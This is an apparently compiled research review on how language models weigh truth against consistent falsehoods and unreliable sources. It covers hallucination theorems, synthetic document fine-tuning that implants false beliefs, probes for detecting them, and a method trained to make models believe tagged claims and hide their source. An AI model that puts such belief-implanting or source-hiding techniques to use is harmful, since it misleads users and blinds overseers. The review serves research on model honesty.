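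Each training set contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one training set, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, the wrong solutions formed a coherent falsehood because they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c would give 2x + 5 for the same problem.

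### Counting every possible wrong answer

Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that this exaggerates the preference whenever an error can take several forms. Suppose a problem has four possible wrong answers, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but not which mistake to expect. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. The right answer is then four times as probable as any single wrong one, though the model has only copied the frequencies in its training data.

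To avoid this, Krestnikov adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong answer)

The table applies both measures to the model that copies frequencies and to one that really does favour the right answer.

| Model | Right answer | Each of four wrong answers | Right against one wrong | Share |
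|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the frequencies | 0.50 | 0.125 | 80% | 50% |
| Favours the right answer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% | 60% |

A share of 50% means no preference, however many wrong answers there are. The second column of the next table shows how often the trained models had a lower average loss per token on the right solution than on the wrong one from the training set.

| Parameters | Random errors: right solution wins | Random errors: right against one wrong | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share |
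|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right answer, a much weaker preference than the 77.6% or 87.4% from the usual comparisons. Smaller models spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. One with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1% on a related test even after training on correct solutions alone.

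No model tended to give the right answer a higher probability than the coherent errors. The shares were slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

The preference for truth over random errors is fairly fragile. A second set of problems gave almost the same figure at 86 million parameters, 59.4%. But when Krestnikov tested models on problems they had not seen in training, the right answer's share was clearly above 50% only in models with at least 418 million parameters and a newer design, at 54–57%. The share could also be too high if a model gives some probability to wrong answers that the generator can't produce, because the formula leaves these out. Krestnikov accepts that the checks don't rule out every bias of this kind.

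The result for coherent errors held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the share stayed between 49% and 51%. It also held when Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs using one consistent set of substitutions, such as changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46–49% of pairs.

When one version was more common than the other, the models preferred it. They preferred the false system in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the mathematical texts, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Each problem had only one false answer here, so the number of wrong answers can't explain these figures.

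### An exception and a withdrawn explanation

Models did favour the truth over one coherent false rule, which added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The right answer's share was 55.6% in the model with 86 million parameters and 62.6% in the smallest, although the two solutions were equally long. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but the rule may have been harder to learn because later steps in the same solution still followed ordinary arithmetic.

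The experiments began with a more ambitious theory based on compression. Reducing the loss is equivalent to finding a shorter encoding of the training text, and a true rule describes many answers very briefly. If training favours whatever compresses best, a false system should do worse the longer its description is.

Krestnikov tested this theory in two ways and then stopped presenting it as a demonstrated mechanism. The first test used two false rules instead of one, choosing between them at random for each problem. The right solution won 79% of comparisons, up from 47%, but its share of the total barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second test kept a single false rule but increased the number of constants a model had to store to apply it from 1 to 64. In the 86-million-parameter model, the right answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared only with the single wrong answer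 from training, but its share of the total fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. In both tests, the apparent preference for truth came from the difficulty of predicting which wrong answer would appear.

Predictability seems to matter more than length. In another experiment, Krestnikov scored models against the same set of possible wrong answers but changed how wrong answers were chosen for the training text. When they were chosen at random, a 474-million-parameter model gave the right answer 54.9% of the probability. When one visible digit in the problem determined the choice, so that the model could learn to predict it, the right answer's share fell to 43.4%. Even then, the model gave the right answer more probability than the specific wrong answer it had seen in training, so the lower share may partly reflect weaker arithmetic.

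Krestnikov concludes that these models fail to filter out falsehoods that are consistent or learnable. The documents used in synthetic document fine-tuning are consistent by design, which may help explain why the method works so well. However, they teach false claims to models that have already learned a lot about the world, whereas Krestnikov's models were trained from scratch on both versions in equal proportion.

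### Facts with no pattern

A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, but a person's birthday, such as Lena Hart's, follows no rule, so a model that has never read it can't work it out.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that ordinary training leads to false statements about such arbitrary facts even when every training document is true. Their proof requires the model to be calibrated, roughly as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Claims that a calibrated language model generates with a given probability also appear in real text with that probability, on average. They argue that training to predict text pushes models towards calibration.

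They then use a method of estimation that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appeared only once, then about 20% of the next facts from the same source will be new. A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for claims it has never seen. No pattern separates the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so almost everything the model generates with that probability is false. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

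hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The terms are:

- **Hallucination rate:** the fraction of the model's output that is false when it writes without a prompt.
- **MF:** the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n.
- **Miscalibration:** how far the model is from being calibrated, from 0 to 1.
- **Facts / possible falsehoods:** the number of true claims of this kind, divided by the number of plausible false ones.
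- **n:** the number of training documents, each of which states at most one fact.

Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear exactly once, miscalibration is 0.02, and every fact has a million plausible falsehoods. The bound is then 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 17% of the claims the model generates will be false.

This version of the bound is useless for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone is about 0.82. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a version that also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". For N training examples about birthdays, it becomes:

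error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Here s is the fraction of examples whose question appears only once with an answer. If s is 0.2 and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least 18% minus any miscalibration. The researchers also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s, so the bound can't be much higher.

### Judging a claim and generating one

Kalai and colleagues reach this result by comparing two tasks. One is to generate a statement, and the other is to decide whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test by accepting a statement if its probability is above a threshold, 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that:

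generation errors ≥ 2 × classification errors − (valid statements / possible errors) − miscalibration

If a model misclassifies 10% of the test and the other terms are small, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong. In this sense, generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that models could recognise new facts before they could state them.

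The test in the theorem uses only the probability the model gives to each statement, so the theorem doesn't require the model to reason about validity. If a birthday never appears in the training data, that probability doesn't indicate which date is right. A model trained on data that contains one false date and not the true one would classify the false date as valid.

### What the bound leaves out

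The bound applies only to models that remain calibrated. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a program could look up answers in a fixed list and otherwise reply "I don't know". Later training can also make a model less calibrated and more truthful, and GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors partly on how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that gives that answer. They suggest stating a confidence threshold in advance and penalising mistakes accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a right answer.

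Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, object that calibration is not the root of the problem. They define a model's innovation as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model that has missed many facts must innovate, and a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops innovating. More data alone cannot remove the errors while the model keeps innovating.

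In these proofs, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. Das and Srivastava note that the framework has no notion of truth based on meaning. If the source were a consistent work of fiction, the same theorems would hold, and a "hallucination" would be any departure from the story.

A more important restriction for this subject is that the bound assumes all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This suits birthdays, but it excludes inference by definition. If a model has read that Hart is a citizen of Japan, some unseen statements about her government become much more likely than others. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, or in references to articles, which usually appear many times. Models have often invented references anyway, so those errors must have other causes. The bound also can't explain why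 a model accepts an inverse-cube law of gravity, since most of physics counts against that law.

For arbitrary facts, experiments support the general idea. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-pair models on film facts. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%. Small transformers fine-tuned on invented biographies showed the same pattern.

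Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models overconfident by repeating 5% of the training examples. In one small model, this cut hallucinations by about 40% with little effect on recall. The timing mattered, and repetition late in training helped two models of one design but made two GPT-2 models worse. The model hallucinated less because it produced familiar statements more often, and it got no better at distinguishing true unfamiliar claims from false ones.

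### Clues about who is writing

In real text, a claim comes with clues about its source, such as its style, where it was published and what else the writer believes. If true claims usually appear near other true claims, a model can predict the rest of a document better by keeping track of whether the writer has been right so far. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* by training a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appeared with other true ones and false statements with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to represent true and false statements differently, which lowered its loss.

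Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had already proposed, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, that models group writers in a similar way. They argued that reliable writers share enough features for a model to learn a "truthful persona", which it can then apply to a writer even on subjects where it has never seen that writer's work.

Researchers tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Before the model began to answer, a linear probe on its hidden states could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others.

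| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers, automatic judge | Truthful answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 24.4% | 15.2% |

The training and test questions had no facts in common, so the model had learned something general. Training on ordinary trivia did not produce the same improvement, which suggests that practice at answering questions wasn't the cause. But the model may have just learned to answer "no", which is often right on this test because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, a gain within the margin of error.

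To control the training data, Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers on equations by invented writers. Each mathematical symbol had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to be "true". When some writers consistently used the true meanings and others the false ones, the model could predict which meaning a new writer would give a symbol, based on that writer's use of other symbols. When no writer was reliable across all the symbols, these predictions failed, and the model predicted that the most truthful new writer would use the false meaning.

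The model's hidden states contained both the true and the false answer, whichever kind of writer it was imitating. It seems to have calculated both and then output the one that suited the writer. If larger models do the same, training for truthfulness may mostly change which answer they output, without teaching them many new facts.

### Learning which source to learn from

A model might also take up more from text that looks reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people random aliases and marked each definition of an alias with one of two meaningless tags. Training had two stages:

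1. The model trained on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases. With the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person in the definition. If the definition matched "xyz" with Cleopatra, for example, the answers described xyz as a queen. With the unreliable tag, the answers never fitted.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but without any questions or answers.

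When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model used the definitions with the reliable tag more than the others. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, since its training loss was almost the same for each. The tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

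They suggest that the first stage aligned the gradients, so that an adjustment that made a reliable definition more probable also tended to make the matching answers more probable. The measured gradients did point in more similar directions for the reliable tag. The effect also weakened with larger batches of training examples, as the theory predicts, but the model's general performance also got worse.

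The effect was small and inconsistent. Among the pretrained Pythia models, it became noticeable only at about a billion parameters, although it also appeared in an image-recognition network and, weakly, in a much smaller language model trained from scratch on a toy task. With the aliases, it usually appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, which fits the reversal curse. When the researchers asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this, but the model may have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag more than to favour those with the reliable one.

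Slocum and colleagues tested more realistic signs of reliability by rewriting documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and found that this made no difference. The documents all supported the same claim, so paying attention to the source would not have helped the model predict the other documents. The large amount of training may also have hidden a small effect. But if earlier training had taught the model to learn much more from respected institutions, Slocum and colleagues would probably have seen a difference.

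Other features of the documents mattered more. Slocum and colleagues started with poor drafts that contradicted the false description in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained obvious gaps such as "[Name Here]". Making the drafts more consistent or more direct about the claim helped a lot, but making them more realistic helped much less. Documents also worked better than the same amount of plain explanation, and it helps to have many varied documents. A developer can do all of this for a false claim.

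### Is trusting a source the same as reasoning about truth?

People also accept most of what they know on trust, and relying on a source with a good record is often sensible. Ordinary training can favour truth in a similarly limited sense, since a model that learns more from an encyclopedia than from an anonymous forum will usually end up with more true claims.

But the training signal in these experiments was agreement with other text. Joshi and colleagues chose the "true" meanings of their symbols at random, so swapping the labels would have left the model's task unchanged. Their models also learned to predict writers who were consistently untruthful. If unreliable writers agreed with one another and outnumbered everyone else, the same process could lead a model to favour their claims.

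A source's usual reliability can even outweigh evidence about a particular claim. In one version of their experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached the reliable tag to definitions that were true 95% of the time and the unreliable tag to definitions that were false 95% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, although its training data included answers that showed which definitions were false. Someone judging each claim on its merits would have used those answers to identify the exceptions.

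Models also respond imperfectly to sources in a prompt. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models responded more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeating claims from less credible sources could reverse models' preference for institutional sources.

A model that stores a fact in its weights may not store the fact's source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe on a model's hidden states, as it answered questions about an alias, to predict which tag had marked the alias's definition. The probe did no better than chance with the standard word order, where the tag came first. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so models can store a source in some cases. In other cases, the source seems to affect how much the model learns from a claim without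 being stored with it. If the source later proved unreliable, the model would have no obvious way to identify which of its beliefs to reconsider.

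## Can a model work out that something it was taught or told is false?

A model has more difficulty checking a claim it was trained on, because the same training may have changed the knowledge it would use to check the claim. A claim that appears only in the prompt leaves that knowledge unchanged, so if the model fails to notice that the claim is false, there must be another cause.

### Twenty-four false claims

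Slocum and colleagues compared how firmly a model holds a false claim after prompting, editing and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). They wrote 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's original training data ends.

| Grade | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees can fly faster than 80 mph when defending their colony | Basic knowledge |
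| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | News in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

In most of the experiments, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B one claim at a time. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the user's first message), and they kept the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each response better fitted the false claim or the truth, and they left out ambiguous responses.

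### Using a claim that nobody mentions

Some tests required the model to apply a false claim that the question didn't mention. These included practical tasks, questions about the claim's direct consequences, and rough numerical estimates. Prompting and SDF usually made the model's responses fit the claim, but AlphaEdit usually didn't.

One of the subtle claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. In the documents, a fictional Dr Elena Marconi had discovered this. When the researchers asked the SDF model to improve a trading program, it built these ratios into the code and cited Marconi. When they asked how much tuition revenue psychology and finance courses bring in, it listed the discovery among the reasons for the courses' growth. In another case, a false belief about gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are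 to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the models gave false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

These results limit what we can conclude from the two-hop experiments. Models sometimes do use the facts they were taught when the training documents are varied and they can write at length. But the scoring was fairly lenient, because it measured which version of the world a response fitted, not whether each step of the reasoning was sound.

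### Challenging the model

Prompting and SDF gave similar results until the researchers challenged the claims. In the Kansas vote, 59% of voters actually rejected the amendment. After the researchers warned each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, the prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, but the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When they asked what was false in a passage containing the claim, the prompted model identified the error, but the SDF model questioned a detail about when an abortion ban took effect and again gave the wrong vote result.

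The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against each claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave in, while SDF models mostly held their position and cited invented details from their training documents. This is limited evidence of poor judgement, because the opposing arguments weren't always good. In the Kansas debate, Claude argued that a four-point margin was too small to have immediate legal effects, an argument a well-informed person would also have rejected. In a stricter test, the researchers pointed out real facts that contradicted the false claim. The SDF models still didn't give it up, and often replied that the matter needed a more nuanced understanding.

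These experiments also tested whether a model could score highly by only pretending to believe a claim. The researchers told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It gave false answers to ordinary questions, but much less often when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave far fewer false answers than the SDF model did about subtle claims and events before the cutoff. Pretence therefore probably does not explain SDF's results on those claims.

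Evidence corrected the SDF models much more effectively than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed and accurate account, they gave far fewer false answers. But when the researchers gave the original model a search result with the false account, it often accepted the falsehood, even though it had learned the truth. For most kinds of claim, the two effects were about the same size. The models seem to have followed whichever authoritative text they were given, so the corrections don't show that they weighed the evidence.

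### Giving the model more time to think

Slocum and colleagues also used SDF on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They tested six claims, two from each grade except events after the cutoff, and lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

- They asked for between 0 and 30 steps of thinking.
- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis.
- They told the model to think for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day.
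- They cut off or extended the reasoning to reach an exact number of tokens.

In every case, the researchers told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts. None of the methods consistently reduced the number of false answers. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that.

The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of responses. In one response about baking, it noted a conflict with the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F but still settled on the false figure of 450 °F.

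Egregious claims were a partial exception. When the model changed its position on one of these, it usually moved towards the truth, whereas on more plausible claims it usually moved away from it. Asking Llama to criticise its own answer and then answer again greatly reduced false answers about egregious claims, but had little effect on the others. This sometimes worked better when the researchers told Llama that a different model had written the answer. A specific instruction to look for errors therefore seems to help more than extra time, provided the model still has strong knowledge that contradicts the claim.

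### Does reasoning training give models a reason to doubt?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training gives models no incentive to question their own firmly held beliefs. This is plausible, because a model rewarded for solving mathematics and programming problems will rarely benefit from doubting an established fact, but they didn't test it. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model to reason, reward only one for finding its own false beliefs, and compare how they respond to SDF.

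One of their experiments shows that models can have the ability to recognise untrustworthy documents without using it during training. The researchers began each training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. When asked, the model easily recognised that such documents weren't trustworthy. Yet training on them implanted the claims about as well as without the notice, except for egregious claims. Teaching a model about SDF beforehand, using 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post on the method, also made no difference.

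However, this experiment tests learning from text, where the loss doesn't depend on truth, rather than reasoning. The researchers did keep the model from adopting the claims by training it on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend a claim was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model answered truthfully. They suspect the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

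A lack of incentive also can't explain every failure. If a model's only information about Indonesia's application comes from the false documents, it can't work out whether Indonesia withdrew it, even if it doubts the documents. The original model knew the truth about the Kansas vote, but SDF may have made that knowledge harder to recall. The hypothesis is most convincing in cases like the cake, where the model recalls the correct information and still dismisses it.

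Greater capability doesn't seem to help by itself. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones adopted false claims at least as readily as smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, adopted them especially readily. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result may not hold for newer models trained to examine their own reasoning.

### Looking for truth in the hidden states

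If a model is only acting as though a claim were true, its hidden states might reveal this. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements about which categories real things belong to, such as whether a particular airline is a company. They applied the probe to true and false answers to questions about each implanted claim, and counted a success for the implant when the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

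After SDF, the probe made this double error for most claims, except the most egregious. It made the same error after prompting, even though prompted models readily dropped the claim when challenged. The probe's result therefore seems to reflect how a model represents a claim in its current context, not how firmly it will hold that claim later. The probe was also less reliable on ordinary conversations, where it classified many falsehoods as true even in the original model.

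The researchers then ran a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the same model and added 20 topics they had left alone. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of the events after the cutoff and three of the five events before it, so the model represented those claims much as it represented real knowledge.

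Even when the probe detects a falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it. When the researchers broke the probe down into more interpretable features, some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical situations or to how normal something sounded. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have detected their style. Even so, when asked whether it held any surprising beliefs, a model often named the implanted claim.

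### Does a model have one belief or several?

All of these tests assume that a model has definite beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question this assumption in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They study tools for detecting deception by AI systems, which need examples where researchers know what the model believes. They argue that a prompt can sometimes change a model's beliefs rather than make it lie. A model that contradicts itself in two conversations might then be honest in both.

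Slocum and colleagues' results fit this view. One of their models applied the inverse-cube law of gravity in some tasks and rejected it in others. A system prompt or a search result could reverse an answer, and sometimes the probe's result too. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single true belief behind a model's answers. But we can still ask when a model rejects a falsehood, and SDF claims survived in many more situations than prompted claims did.

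In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) deliberately made a model's beliefs depend on its prompt. SDF requires a new training run for each set of claims, so they tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag. They generated about 10,000 false claims and wrote synthetic documents about them. During training, each document followed a tag containing its claim, and the loss covered only the document. They also included some true claims, and ordinary questions with a missing, empty or irrelevant tag.

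They then tested the model, a version of Qwen3-8B, on claims it had never seen. An answer counted towards the "belief rate" only if it followed the false claim and didn't mention the tag or the prompt, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 claims to 10,000, each tenfold increase added an average of about 0.1.

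Part of this increase arose because the training largely removed the model's habit of mentioning its source. When the original model went along with a false claim, it almost always said that the information came from the prompt, which helps anyone who wants to judge the claim later.

The implanted beliefs were also weaker than those from SDF. The new method came close to SDF on estimates and questions about consequences, for every grade except events after the cutoff. It did worse on questions that assumed the truth and when a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the claim. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate on several tests but slightly lowered it on questions that assumed the truth. They caution that the extra training may have taught the model to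 hide its source without making it believe the claim more.

The researchers also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state in the middle layers points towards. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely as for true claims. This makes it less likely that the trained model was simply pretending to believe the claims, although it could represent doubt in ways that these words don't capture.

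Sutradhar and Roger also found that SDF can damage a model's judgement more generally. They asked models whether various people, places and things were real, including famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts and invented ones such as the Ondari River. Models that had learned a single false claim through SDF became much worse at telling real things from fictional ones. The model with the tag kept most of this ability.

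### An impossible statistic among four sources

A false claim in the prompt should be easier to catch, especially if the model knows enough to see that it can't be true. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models read workplace messages in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers a company had retained. They then had to give their own estimate.

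In one version, three sources gave figures averaging about 82%, while an analyst reported 49% from a survey of 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval about 4 percentage points wide, not 0.06, so the reported interval is impossible. The researchers measured the analyst's influence as follows:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

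The influence is 0 if the model answers 82% and 1 if it answers 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval looked suspicious, but it still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52–55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

When the models reviewed the claim alone, they identified the impossible confidence interval 95–100% of the time. Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific error, because the models criticised every claim, including valid ones. The models identified an impossible p-value in a marketing example at most 23% of the time. Their difficulty in spotting that error is enough to explain why they also failed when the claim appeared among several sources.

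The researchers also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. The table shows the influence of the source that disagreed with the others, across all three subjects.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
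| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics had almost as much influence as valid ones. However, a source had almost no influence if its method sounded technical but made no sense for the subject. The models' answers appear to have depended on whether the writing resembled competent analysis, but not on whether the numbers were possible.

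The checklist seems to have helped models tell valid statistics from impossible ones. The difference in how much they trusted the two grew in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Claude Opus 4.5, for example. Pradhan and Goley are more pessimistic. They conclude that the checklist produced general scepticism instead, because the models that trusted impossible statistics less also tended to trust valid ones less. The checklist also required knowing the likely errors in advance. A more general instruction to check that each source's numbers were consistent clearly widened the difference only in Claude Opus 4.5.

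Linear probes suggest that the models often don't perform the check. In Qwen and OLMo, probes could distinguish valid from impossible numbers when the claim appeared alone, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the same claim appeared among four sources, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The task also changed, from reviewing statistics to estimating a quantity. Either way, a model that can check a number when asked may not do so when it needs the check for another task.

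This supports the idea that training gives models too little incentive to check. Pradhan and Goley report that the later training stages they examined made models rely more on competent-sounding writing without teaching them to verify numbers. Difficulty retrieving a newly learned fact can't explain the failure here, because the sample size and the interval were both in the prompt.

### Advice from a source known to be wrong

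A reader can also judge a claim by its source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on multiple-choice questions followed by a hint, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers repeated each question up to 500 times to measure how the probability of each answer changed.

They measured the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the suggested answer. In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's hint raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average. An increase of 2 would raise an answer's probability from 25% to 71%.

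For a source with a stated accuracy, there is a right amount to change. Suppose a question has four options and the source is right with probability r. If it is wrong, it picks one of the three wrong options at random, each with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of the suggested answer should then change by:

ln(3r / (1 − r))

At an accuracy of 25%, the hint is no better than a random guess and should not change the probability of the suggested answer. Below 25%, it should make that answer less likely. But both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt stated that the source was right 0% of the time, which should have led them to rule that answer out. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

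Attributing the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" reduced its effect but didn't reverse it. The average increase was still 0.44, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25% to 34%. The models could use explicit negative information, and became much less likely to answer C when told that a professor thought the answer was not C. But they failed to infer that an answer must be wrong if a source that is always wrong suggests it.

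Guo and colleagues suggest that reward-based training may teach models to follow hints. A small network trained from scratch learned to follow a useless source of hints as well as a useful one when it was rewarded equally for following either. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it is why the language models behaved this way. The language models all had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, because larger ones would have been too expensive to test so many times.

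Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested larger models on 5,000 questions in five languages. After a model had answered a question correctly, they repeated the question and added that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often the models switched to that option, by the source's stated accuracy.

| Model | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate |
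|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching to the source's answer is sometimes reasonable. Without hints, the models got 43–59% of the questions right, so a source that is right 90% of the time is more reliable than they are. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the source's answer 4%. By the same kind of calculation, the source's answer becomes about five times as likely as the model's if the source is 90% accurate, but the model's answer remains more likely if the source is 50% or 20% accurate. Gemma's pattern is therefore fairly sensible, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly responded to the stated accuracy.

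How a source is described can also matter a great deal. The models switched 41.1% of the time when told that a "subject expert" had chosen the wrong option, compared with 12.5% when told that "most people" had. Ravikiran and Vohra told the models to answer with a single letter and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the models had little chance to weigh the source. They also didn't report how often models switched to the same option when the added sentence was irrelevant, so the smallest figures may be random variation.

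### Correct facts that the model lacks

These failures of judgement occur even when all the relevant information is in the prompt. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of whether a model uses the facts it is given. They split 1,500 questions into the facts each one required and asked a model about every fact ten times. If the correct answer wasn't the most common response, they counted the fact as missing and supplied it. Some of the missing facts contradicted what the model believed, such as who was currently prime minister, while others may have been unknown to it.

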